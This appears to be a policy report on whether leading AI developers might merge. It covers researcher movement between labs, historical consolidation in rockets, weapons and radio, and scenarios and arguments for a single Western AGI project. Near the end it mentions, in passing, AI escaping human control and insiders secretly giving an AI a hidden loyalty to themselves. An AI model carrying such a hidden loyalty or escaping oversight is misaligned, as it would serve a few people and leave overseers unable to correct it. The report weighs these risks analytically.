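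Investors are still willing to fund new AI developers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence and then recruited more DeepMind veterans (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In August, Kumar (2026) reported in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* that the four had founded Discovery Loop. By December it had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Well-known founders can evidently bring colleagues with them, but both companies have narrower aims than OpenAI or Anthropic. Silver wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, and Discovery Loop concentrates on science.

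### The bidding for researchers

In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) also mentions an offer of more than $1 billion, reportedly from one of the large companies. Altman had an interest in making a competitor look desperate, and Meta's technology chief told staff that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Figures OpenAI gave its investors, reported by the Wall Street Journal, are a better guide to ordinary pay. According to those figures, share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

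Such offers make sense for a company that already spends heavily on compute. Paying 50 researchers $100 million each would cost $5 billion, about 7% of what Meta spent on data centres and other capital investment in 2025. The same sum is more than four times what Discovery Loop has raised.

The highest bidder has not won most of the competition for staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

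| Developer | People hired for each one who left | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | About 12 | Second quarter of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 |

These ratios exaggerate differences in loyalty, because a fast-growing company hires many people whatever its staff think of it. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of the staff it had at the start of the year and OpenAI about 21%. On these estimates, the gap in departure rates is still large, but closer to threefold than fourfold.

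An earlier report by the venture capital firm SignalFire also found that more engineers were moving to Anthropic than leaving it for its rivals. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. DeepMind's high retention rate suggests that its difficulty keeping staff is recent.

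Nolan's figures imply that DeepMind gained language-model researchers overall, although Zeki described a net loss. Zeki did so because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. However, two people joined for every one who left, so DeepMind would have gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost. The people it lost may well have been more experienced than those it gained, as Noam Shazeer's departure suggests. Kahn (2026) reports in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that Shazeer left for OpenAI 22 months after the Character.AI deal brought him back to Google.

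Long non-competes did not prevent these losses, and they may have made recruitment harder. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including low morale and the pressure to build products. But a Michigan lawyer interviewed by Marx and colleagues had noticed a similar problem decades earlier. Employers there liked non-competes as a "hiring shield" until they realised the same rules kept them from hiring their competitors' staff.

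The news site OODA Loop reported that Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that he said people were staying anyway. Anthropic's mission probably helped, but so did the prospect of owning shares before it went public. The shares are now less of an attraction because Nvidia's purchase in November valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion. A new employee's shares can grow tenfold only if the company becomes worth $11 trillion, while a start-up worth $5 billion has far more room to grow. Amodei has reportedly warned his staff that more and more recruits come for the money, and such people may leave for a better opportunity.

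### Whether leavers restore competition

Most people who leave a large developer join another one. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. When researchers move, their new employer learns which approaches worked and which to avoid, so it becomes harder for any developer to keep a long lead. These moves matter more now that developers publish less. DeepMind, for example, has introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI.

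The same flows can also strengthen the leaders. Of the people who left DeepMind, 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, and most of the researchers who left Thinking Machines went to OpenAI. If people keep moving to the leading companies, talent will concentrate without any merger. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would make this worse, because people unhappy at one could no longer move to the other, and the merged company would have less need to compete on pay or working conditions.

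One company would struggle to employ everyone capable of advancing AI. Altman told CNBC in 2025 that companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the remaining ideas for superintelligence. But he also thought that many thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, were capable of the work. If he is right about that, a merged developer could hire every famous researcher and still face capable newcomers, as long as the newcomers could get chips.

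Chips are now the more serious obstacle. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in 2021, and Discovery Loop raised almost ten times as much in its own. But if spending on compute for frontier systems has kept tripling each year, it has grown 243-fold since 2021, and relative to that spending Discovery Loop has about one twenty-fifth of what Anthropic started with. Its $1.2 billion would pay for about 12 days of the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX. A newcomer would need less capacity than that, because Anthropic uses much of it to serve customers, but would still have to raise more money soon. The most likely backers include the cloud and chip companies that already own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic.

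Automated AI research could weaken the check further. A researcher who leaves today carries years of experience that the former employer cannot take back. If AI systems do most of the research, more of the know-how will be in model weights and internal software, which departing researchers cannot legally take. A small team could in principle make up for this by renting AI researchers. However, leading developers keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, and their terms of service restrict customers from using their public models to build competitors. Open-weight models have fewer such restrictions but are some months behind.

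If AI could do their research, employees would lose influence over mergers as well as the ability to found rivals. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could force Sam Altman's return by threatening to leave because the company was worth little without them. The same threat would be much less effective at a developer whose AI could continue the research after they left.

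## Past industries that merged down to one or a few suppliers

If employees can no longer stop a merger, more depends on what the government wants. The US government has encouraged or allowed competitors to combine in rockets, weapons and radio, and each time it later acted to protect or restore competition. These cases illustrate how consolidation can happen and end, but not how often it happens, because they leave out the strategic industries in which nobody merged.

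| | Rockets: United Launch Alliance | Weapons makers after 1993 | Radio: RCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | Boeing and Lockheed Martin, later with the Pentagon's support | The Pentagon, and companies short of work | The Navy and General Electric |
| Legal basis | A settlement with the FTC under ordinary merger law | Ordinary merger reviews, without an exemption | Patent licences between companies, without a special law |
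| How long dominance lasted | Seven to ten years | Over 25 years so far | 13 years in its original form |
| What ended it | SpaceX's entry and the Pentagon's decision to reopen competition | Nothing yet, though the government stopped a further large merger in 1998 | An antitrust settlement in 1932 |

### Two rocket makers become one

In 1995 the Pentagon began a programme to buy new rockets for military and intelligence satellites. It planned to choose one contractor but kept two after forecasts of a large commercial launch market. That market never appeared, according to *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (Chaplain, 2014), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Boeing had developed the Delta IV and Lockheed Martin the Atlas V, and both companies now depended on the government. In May 2005 they announced a joint venture, United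 Launch Alliance (ULA), to build and launch both rockets.

Boeing and Lockheed Martin were the only American companies that could launch the government's heavier satellites, and the government could not use foreign rockets. If the two had equal shares, their joint venture would raise the HHI from 5,000 to 10,000. Moiseyev (2006), writing to the Pentagon for the FTC's staff, predicted a "durable monopoly". Developing a rocket took many years and more than $1 billion, and he thought a newcomer such as SpaceX would need even longer to win the trust of customers whose satellites cost about $1 billion each. The companies claimed the venture would save about $150 million a year, but Moiseyev doubted that the government would receive much of this without a competitor to push prices down.

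In its reply that August, the Department of Defense (2006) supported the venture because it expected more reliable launches. It acknowledged that prices might rise over the long term and concluded that the savings did not justify the loss of competition. National policy required two families of rockets so that one could keep flying if the other failed, and recovering from a failure took seven months on average. But there were too few launches to keep two separate workforces well practiced, and past data showed that rockets failed less often when teams launched more often. Rivalry also slowed repairs. When Boeing needed Lockheed's batteries to fix a fault in the Delta IV, contract problems between the companies delayed the work by more than two months.

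The FTC alleged in October 2006 that the venture would violate section 7 of the Clayton Act, but settled the case the same day by a 5–0 vote. It left the monopoly in place and imposed three conditions to limit the side effects:

- ULA had to cooperate on equal terms with all makers of government satellites.
- Boeing's and Lockheed's satellite businesses had to give other rocket companies equal consideration.
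- All three companies had to protect confidential information they received from competitors.

*Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic* (Kovacic, 2007) gives the reasoning of three of the five commissioners. Kovacic argued that authorities should test national security claims in the usual way, by asking how a merger would affect price, quality and innovation. They should also presume that the country needs at least two suppliers of every weapon system. He thought the small number of launches outweighed that presumption, because dividing them would leave both companies' teams with too little experience to stay proficient.

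### SpaceX breaks the monopoly

ULA was as reliable as the Pentagon had hoped. At a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2014 (*Senate Hearing 113-762*), Senator Richard Shelby credited the programme with 68 successful missions in a row.

The merger's effect on costs is harder to isolate. According to Chaplain, the Pentagon put mission success ahead of cost control until 2010, when officials forecast that costs would rise at an unsustainable rate. SpaceNews reported a GAO estimate that the programme's unit costs rose by 222% over two decades, after adjusting for inflation. But that period began long before ULA existed and includes the collapse of commercial demand, so the merger cannot explain the whole increase. In testimony, Chaplain also mentioned the practice of buying rockets one at a time.

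SpaceX had opposed the venture from the start. Space Law Probe's *Commenting on ULA* (2006) records the company's complaint to the FTC that ULA violated antitrust law, an argument it had already made in federal court without success. The Pentagon accepted a monopoly when it sent its letter supporting ULA, but three days later NASA selected SpaceX, a future competitor to ULA, for up to $278 million to develop cargo flights.

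The Pentagon's 2011 strategy allowed for competition, but the Air Force still gave ULA a large order without it. Musk (2014) told senators that competition would save taxpayers more than $1 billion a year, and a month later SpaceX sued the Air Force over the order. They settled in January 2015. The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 that May, and SpaceX won its first contract under the programme in 2016.

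Sources differ on when the monopoly ended. McCall (2020), in *National Security Space Launch*, gives 2006 to 2013 as the period with one provider, while GAO's *National Security Space Launch* (2025) describes ULA as the Air Force's only provider for a decade. The 2013 end date fits the Pentagon's change of buying policy, and GAO's longer period fits SpaceX's first contract. Space Force officials told GAO that competition saved $7.1 billion from 2012 to 2021, though they run the policy they were assessing.

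In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 of its most demanding launches among SpaceX (28), ULA (19) and Blue Origin (7). These shares give an HHI of about 4,095, equivalent to about 2.4 equal-sized suppliers. In practice, the Pentagon has had less choice. Novelly (2026), in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*, reports that ULA's new Vulcan rocket failed on a commercial flight in November 2026, months after a booster problem had interrupted its military launches. Blue Origin's rocket exploded on the launchpad in May and still lacked the required certification flights. In October the Space Force reassigned six launches to SpaceX (SatNews, *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026).

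SpaceX made 85% of all American launches in 2025, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). That share implies an HHI of at least 7,225 and an effective number of suppliers of at most 1.4. SpaceX entered the market as a newcomer, ended ULA's monopoly, and is now close to having one itself. It did this by outpacing ULA, without buying it. The Pentagon now worries about SpaceX's plan to phase out the Falcon 9.

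### The Pentagon's call for defence mergers

Boeing and Lockheed Martin had grown so large partly through an earlier wave of mergers that the Pentagon encouraged. In 1993, after the Cold War, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told the heads of the leading contractors over dinner that the shrinking budget could not support them all. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the evening the Last Supper. The Pentagon also let merged companies bill the government, through their contracts, for some of the cost of closing plants and moving staff if it expected savings. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

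The Justice Department and the FTC reviewed contractors' mergers under the ordinary antitrust rules and asked the Pentagon for its opinion. The agencies sometimes allowed a monopoly in a single product. In 1997, as Kovacic recounts, the Justice Department let Raytheon buy Hughes's missile business, although the two were the only producers of an important air-to-air missile. Raytheon had agreed to prices meant to pass savings on to the Air Force.

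The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of prime contractors, which sell directly to the government, fell from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of suppliers fell from 13 to three for tactical missiles, from eight to three for military aeroplanes and from eight to two for surface ships. Such counts can be misleading, as the table that gives these supplier numbers also lists Boeing and Lockheed as separate rocket suppliers in 2020, 14 years after they formed ULA. It also omits SpaceX, perhaps because it covers only expendable rockets.

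Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman in July 1997. The Justice Department sued to block the merger in March 1998, arguing that it would harm competition in military aircraft and electronics. The Pentagon supported the suit, having decided five years after the Last Supper that consolidation had gone far enough. The companies abandoned the merger in July 1998, before a trial, so no court ruled on it.

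It has generally held to that view, with ULA as the main exception. In 2001 the Department of Defense opposed General Dynamics' proposed purchase of Newport News, which would have created a monopoly in nuclear shipbuilding. It later said that the shipyards' merger, unlike ULA, offered no national-security benefit to justify the loss of competition. Lockheed dropped its planned purchase of the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in February 2022 after the FTC sued, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake*.

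But the government never broke up the companies that had already merged, and the five remain dominant. The Department of Defense found that studies had not shown a strong link between consolidation and higher prices for weapons programmes. It was more worried about shortages of essential supplies and weaker incentives to innovate.

### The Navy and the radio patents

The Navy had pushed for a strong American radio company much earlier. A subsidiary of the British company Marconi dominated commercial radio in the United States, and in 1919 Marconi was negotiating to buy powerful transmitters from General Electric. Navy officers urged General Electric not to sell. Congress had declined to put radio under government ownership, so the officers supported a private company. That October, General Electric created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over the American Marconi business.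 RCA limited foreign shareholders to 20%, and a naval officer attended its board meetings without a vote.

RCA also solved a patent problem. AT&T owned the patent on the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified radio signals, and Marconi's subsidiary owned the patent on the earlier two-element tube that it improved on. Neither company could legally make the three-element tube without the other's permission. During the First World War, manufacturers could use each other's inventions because the government protected them from patent lawsuits, but that protection ended with the war.

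By 1921, RCA was pooling about 2,000 patents with General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse and United Fruit, which used radio to direct its banana ships. The companies also divided up the business. General Electric and Westinghouse, for example, made radio sets for RCA to sell. The companies relied on their ordinary right to license patents, and the Navy's support gave them no immunity from antitrust law.

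Broadcasting then created a mass market that few had planned for. Many small manufacturers sold radio sets, often infringing patents that RCA did not begin licensing widely until 1927. The market's rapid growth limited RCA's share of sales, but its competitors still depended on its patents.

The FTC brought a complaint against RCA in 1924 and dropped it four years later. The Justice Department sued in 1930. A settlement in November 1932 made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their RCA shares and ended the exclusive licences. RCA became an independent competitor of its former owners. It kept considerable power through its patents until 1958, when another settlement required it to license many of them without royalties.

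### How well the comparison fits AI

| | Rockets, 2006 | Weapons, 1990s | Radio, 1920s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main customers | US government | US government | Households and shipping | Over a billion users, plus businesses and governments |
| Pace of technology | Slow | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Main barrier to entry | Development cost and a record of safe launches | Few new programmes | Patents | Chips, money and researchers |
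| Foreign competitors | Excluded from government launches | Mostly excluded | RCA took over the main one in the US | Chinese developers |

The rocket and weapons cases fit AI poorly because one buyer dominated both markets. The Pentagon accepted higher prices when it accepted ULA, but it would largely pay them itself. It could not accept higher prices on behalf of AI's customers. The defence contracts of 2025 were worth up to $200 million per developer, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A Pentagon letter supporting a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic should therefore count for less than its letter about ULA did.

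ULA could still be a useful precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic. The commissioners who joined Kovacic treated reliability as part of quality and let it outweigh the creation of a monopoly. That reasoning would help the two companies if they presented safety as part of a model's quality. They could also compare scarce chips to scarce launches, but that comparison is weaker. ULA's parents had too few launches to keep two teams practised, while AI developers have more work than their chips can handle. Companies are also building more data centres, whereas the Pentagon expected no growth in launches.

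A collapse in demand could push AI developers to merge, as shrinking budgets did with weapons makers. The Department of Defense cites a study that found $10 billion to $11 billion of defence mergers a year when military spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year when spending grew after 2001.

Radio is the closest of the three industries to AI. It had many customers, changed quickly and involved a foreign rival that worried the government. RCA and its partners still dominated it for a long time because they controlled patents on inventions that others needed. No AI developer is known to hold patents that could shut out its rivals. The nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips, so a merger that gave a developer control over chips would be more dangerous than one that combined only models and staff.

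The Navy backed RCA because it feared a foreign rival, which makes RCA a precedent for supporting a merger of American AI developers to beat China. But Chinese developers also give customers an alternative to a dominant American company, and ULA's customers had no such alternative.

The biggest difference from AI is how much time the government had. In all three cases it took about four or five years to make its first clear move towards more competition: the FTC's complaint of 1924, the lawsuit of 1998 and the rocket strategy of 2011. Results took longer in radio and rockets. The government could wait because ULA's rockets did not help it design better ones, so SpaceX could still catch up a decade later. If a merged AI developer's models could improve themselves, five years might be long enough for it to gain a lead that no competitor could close. If they could not, newcomers could catch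 up much faster than in rockets. SpaceX won its first contract under the Pentagon's rocket programme 14 years after its founding, while xAI reached the top three AI developers within 17 months.

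## Scenarios, simulation games and arguments about one merged project

Researchers and former insiders have worked out several ways to combine the leading AI developers, and in October 2026 Sam Altman raised the idea with OpenAI's staff. The US government once encouraged weapons makers to merge, but it has not publicly pressed these developers to do so.

### Altman's three endgames

Altman preferred an international regulator to a merger of the main laboratories, and rejected the third endgame that The Information reported, in which one company takes away everyone else's chips. According to 龙, he added that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for. But *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (The News International, 2026) reported that he also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

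Altman acknowledged that both a regulator and a merger would need companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale. If every developer keeps racing until they reach a deal, a merger may become harder to agree on, because any developer that pulls ahead will want better terms.

Altman called the merger the Demis plan because Demis Hassabis had suggested a CERN for AI about ten years earlier. In July 2026 Hassabis publicly proposed something much looser, a standards body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Altman was among those who praised it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Within five weeks, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Neither Google nor Anthropic has publicly agreed to a merger.

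The name of the Eliezer plan is misleading too. Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI, in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) to illustrate how drastic an action might be needed to stop others from building dangerous AI. He wrote that he was not proposing it. Some OpenAI employees took Altman's use of the name as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its leading figures. Even if they misread Altman, their reaction suggests that the two companies would have to overcome a lot of mistrust to merge.

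Since that meeting, Altman has continued to argue for coordination between separate companies. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November that Altman and Greg Brockman want the laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

### Scenarios in which the government combines the developers

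Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it might be a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, with the companies joining more or less voluntarily. The core researchers would then move to a secure site. He argued that start-ups could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that a technology with so much military power needed a government chain of command.

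The deadline for his prediction has not passed, and the government has become more involved. By mid-July 2026 it had intervened twice in five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios. But the developers are still separate companies. This fits an objection in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They point out that a government can be heavily involved in AI through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies, without creating a single project.

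*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario with two endings. In the ending where the United States slows down, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to the leader, OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50% and helps it stay ahead of China while it makes its models safer. The five companies would keep their names and shareholders but could no longer compete at the frontier.

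The law may not give the government that much power. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the act mainly makes companies fill the government's orders first, and gives the government less power to direct them in other ways. Ownership would also be a complication, because Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so the government would have to take over contracts as well as chips.

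Scenarios like *AI 2027* help find such missing steps because they have to describe who does what and in which order. They cannot show how probable a merger is, because a story made of plausible events can still be unlikely. If a story needs ten events in a row, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 11%.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

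In a simulation game, unlike in a written scenario, other players can disrupt a plan. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on the memories of three facilitators who ran the game Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, played two governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covered two years, each team chose two policy actions and divided its research effort among possible technologies. Teams could keep some of these choices secret. The facilitator then decided what happened, often with dice.

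In the games, all the teams tried to gather researchers, chips and data. When developers combined, governments were usually behind it. American government players tried to persuade companies to join forces, and joint organisations tended to appear midway through a game. Towards the end, China often nationalised its companies, while the United States formed partnerships with its own. These American companies often kept the final decision on deploying the most advanced AI, and the government protected them with military force. A company could therefore remain in charge of a merged project under government protection.

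The games' facilitators thought nationalisation solved the coordination problem best, especially when combined with an agreement between countries. But when countries agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the second-placed alliance of a government and its companies attacked the leader to stop it reaching the most advanced AI. A merger could increase that danger by making one side's lead larger and more visible.

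Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators were unsure whether this resistance reflected a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination. They mentioned the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s as a precedent.

The facilitators made American nationalisation pass extra checks, such as one for opposition in Congress, so its rarity in the games partly reflects their existing beliefs. With only two company teams, the game could hardly test a merger of five American developers. The evidence is also weak because the facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and had helped design the game.

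The players were well informed, however. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, so their choices are some evidence of what knowledgeable people overlook under pressure. Facilitators gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI an explicit chance to wait in almost every game, and no team delayed over an imminent safety concern. But the share of games that ended in a partnership would be a poor estimate of the real probability of one.

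### Two plans for getting to one project

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, which would grow in five stages:

1. The partners agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The project builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model.
3. If this goes well, the partners pay for larger clusters, one generation at a time.
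4. The project absorbs the remaining private and national projects.
5. It becomes the main place for arms-control-style monitoring agreements with adversaries.

In the fourth stage, chip suppliers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. This stage would not ban private companies from training frontier models. A company could join the partnership, train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield thinks this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

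A delay in getting chips could be enough to force the choice. Belfield expects the partnership to decide on a new generation every one to two years. If frontier compute triples each year, a company one generation behind would have a third to a ninth of the partnership's compute. The partners would also have to control the chip factories, because Google designs its own chips.

He argues for public money because clusters may become too expensive for companies. That argument has weakened, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each committed to spend more than $700 billion on compute. These commitments run for years and also cover the compute used to serve customers, but they suggest that private money can fund very large clusters. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost a government about $2.35 trillion at their November 2026 valuations.

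Belfield ranks the allied partnership against purely private development and a project run by the US government alone, with 1 as the best score.

| Quality | Private companies | US government alone | US, allies and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
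| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are his own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on them. The partnership ranks first on five qualities but last on feasibility, and its advantages matter only if governments can build it. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a broader project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies for civilian AI.

A company could also do the merging itself, with official support. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a publicly traded company, AGI Corp, that people and governments around the world can invest in. In the version with a single leading company, AGI Corp buys its competitors and merges them into its own research. Official backing lowers its cost of capital, governments may restrict its rivals' access to chips, and the US government agrees not to enforce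 antitrust law against it. Since state attorneys general could still sue, Congress would probably also have to pass an antitrust exemption.

Bostrom does not choose between one leading company and several. If several compete and one refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it for the profit. A single company could refuse without losing the market to a rival, so people who want the leading developer to be able to refuse have a reason to prefer one company. But competition would pass more of the profits on to customers.

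Bostrom is more confident that worldwide share ownership would spread the benefits more fairly than an American government project would. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a government project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because the United States has only 4.2% of the world's people. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, and it is a poor guide to who would control the company. Bostrom's example allows founders to hold shares with 1,000 votes each, so a few people could still control a company that millions own.

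### Would one project be better than several?

Hadshar and Davidson compared a single Western AGI project with several. Their best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain.

The clearest benefit of a merger is that Western developers would have no Western competitor to hurry them. But teams inside one project could still race each other, and a regulator might slow separate companies down without a merger. Competition can also make developers more careful, as when they look for faults in each other's models or publish safety research to seem more responsible. Supporters of a merger can reply that good regulation is hard to write for a new kind of risk. Altman's remark about losing ground supports their case, because it suggests that even a chief executive who wants restraint will not slow down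 alone.

A merger of only two or three developers would bring little of this benefit but would still concentrate power.

One project could pool all the West's chips and build a bigger lead over China, which would give it time to pause before the most dangerous step. But bureaucracy might slow an American project, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it difficult to order a pause. Hadshar and Davidson also expect China to respond by combining its own developers and trying harder to steal model weights. The best reply is that China may not have enough chips to keep up, however well it organises its developers. Belfield adds that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from an allied project, because it would be hard to secretly persuade so many governments and companies to support one.

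**Security of model weights.** Supporters have a stronger argument here. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese spies and saboteurs threaten frontier AI research. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Only the fourth and fifth are meant to stop a determined state.

Fewer projects also give thieves fewer chances. If three laboratories each have an independent 20% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 49%. Even if a merged project faced twice the risk of a single laboratory, or 40%, theft would be less likely overall. But its weights would probably be more valuable, so attackers would try harder to steal them.

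Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies, though they admit they are not security experts. Belfield describes high security as involving windowless rooms, intrusive background checks and restrictions on travel, which would make it harder to hire and keep researchers, whether at one merged project or at several companies. The problem would be worse for a merged project, because researchers who disliked the rules would have no other frontier laboratory in the West to move to.

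**Innovation.** A merger would end duplicated training runs, but it would also end some independent attempts to find a better method. Belfield worries that one project might impose a single approach to training, with unintended consequences. A merged project could keep several research teams to avoid this, but it would then eliminate less duplication.

Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. It would face no comparable Western competitor, so it could keep its best models to itself without being forced to sell them. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and the motive to expose abuses. The project would also work more closely with the government, which could make it easier for a small group to take permanent control of a country. They add that a few people could more easily give the AI a hidden loyalty to themselves if there were fewer independent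 experts to discover it.

Supporters can answer that careful design would limit these dangers. The project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share its models with private companies that adapt them and sell access. Parliaments and courts could oversee it. Hadshar and Davidson like some of these ideas but have not seen a convincing plan for enforcing them. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, whereas a single project would share its models only because a policy required it to, and a later government could change the policy.

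Belfield answers that allies and companies could threaten to leave the partnership. But he expects the US government to make the main decisions and to keep the clusters on American soil. The allies would therefore have the most influence while the project still needed their chips and money, and less once it had its own powerful AI. Bostrom would put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. This would give foreign governments some protection against Washington, but none against the company's leaders.

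Some supporters of a single merged project argue that rising costs will eventually leave only one project anyway, so governments should start designing a good one now. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early start would be better if a single project were certain, but they don't think it is. If the market brings in more than twice the cost of developing AGI, two companies can split it equally and both profit. They also suggest that a government could stop a leader from pulling away, without a merger, by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If compute triples each year, a tenfold gap is about two years of growth, or less once better algorithms are counted. That would keep rivals competitive at today's pace of progress, but even a gap of a few months might be too large if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

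The disagreement depends heavily on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others in the field do. Suppose a merger would halve that risk but add ten percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the misalignment risk at 10% should oppose the merger, because it would remove five points of risk and add ten. If they put it at 50%, they should support the merger, because it would remove 25 points.
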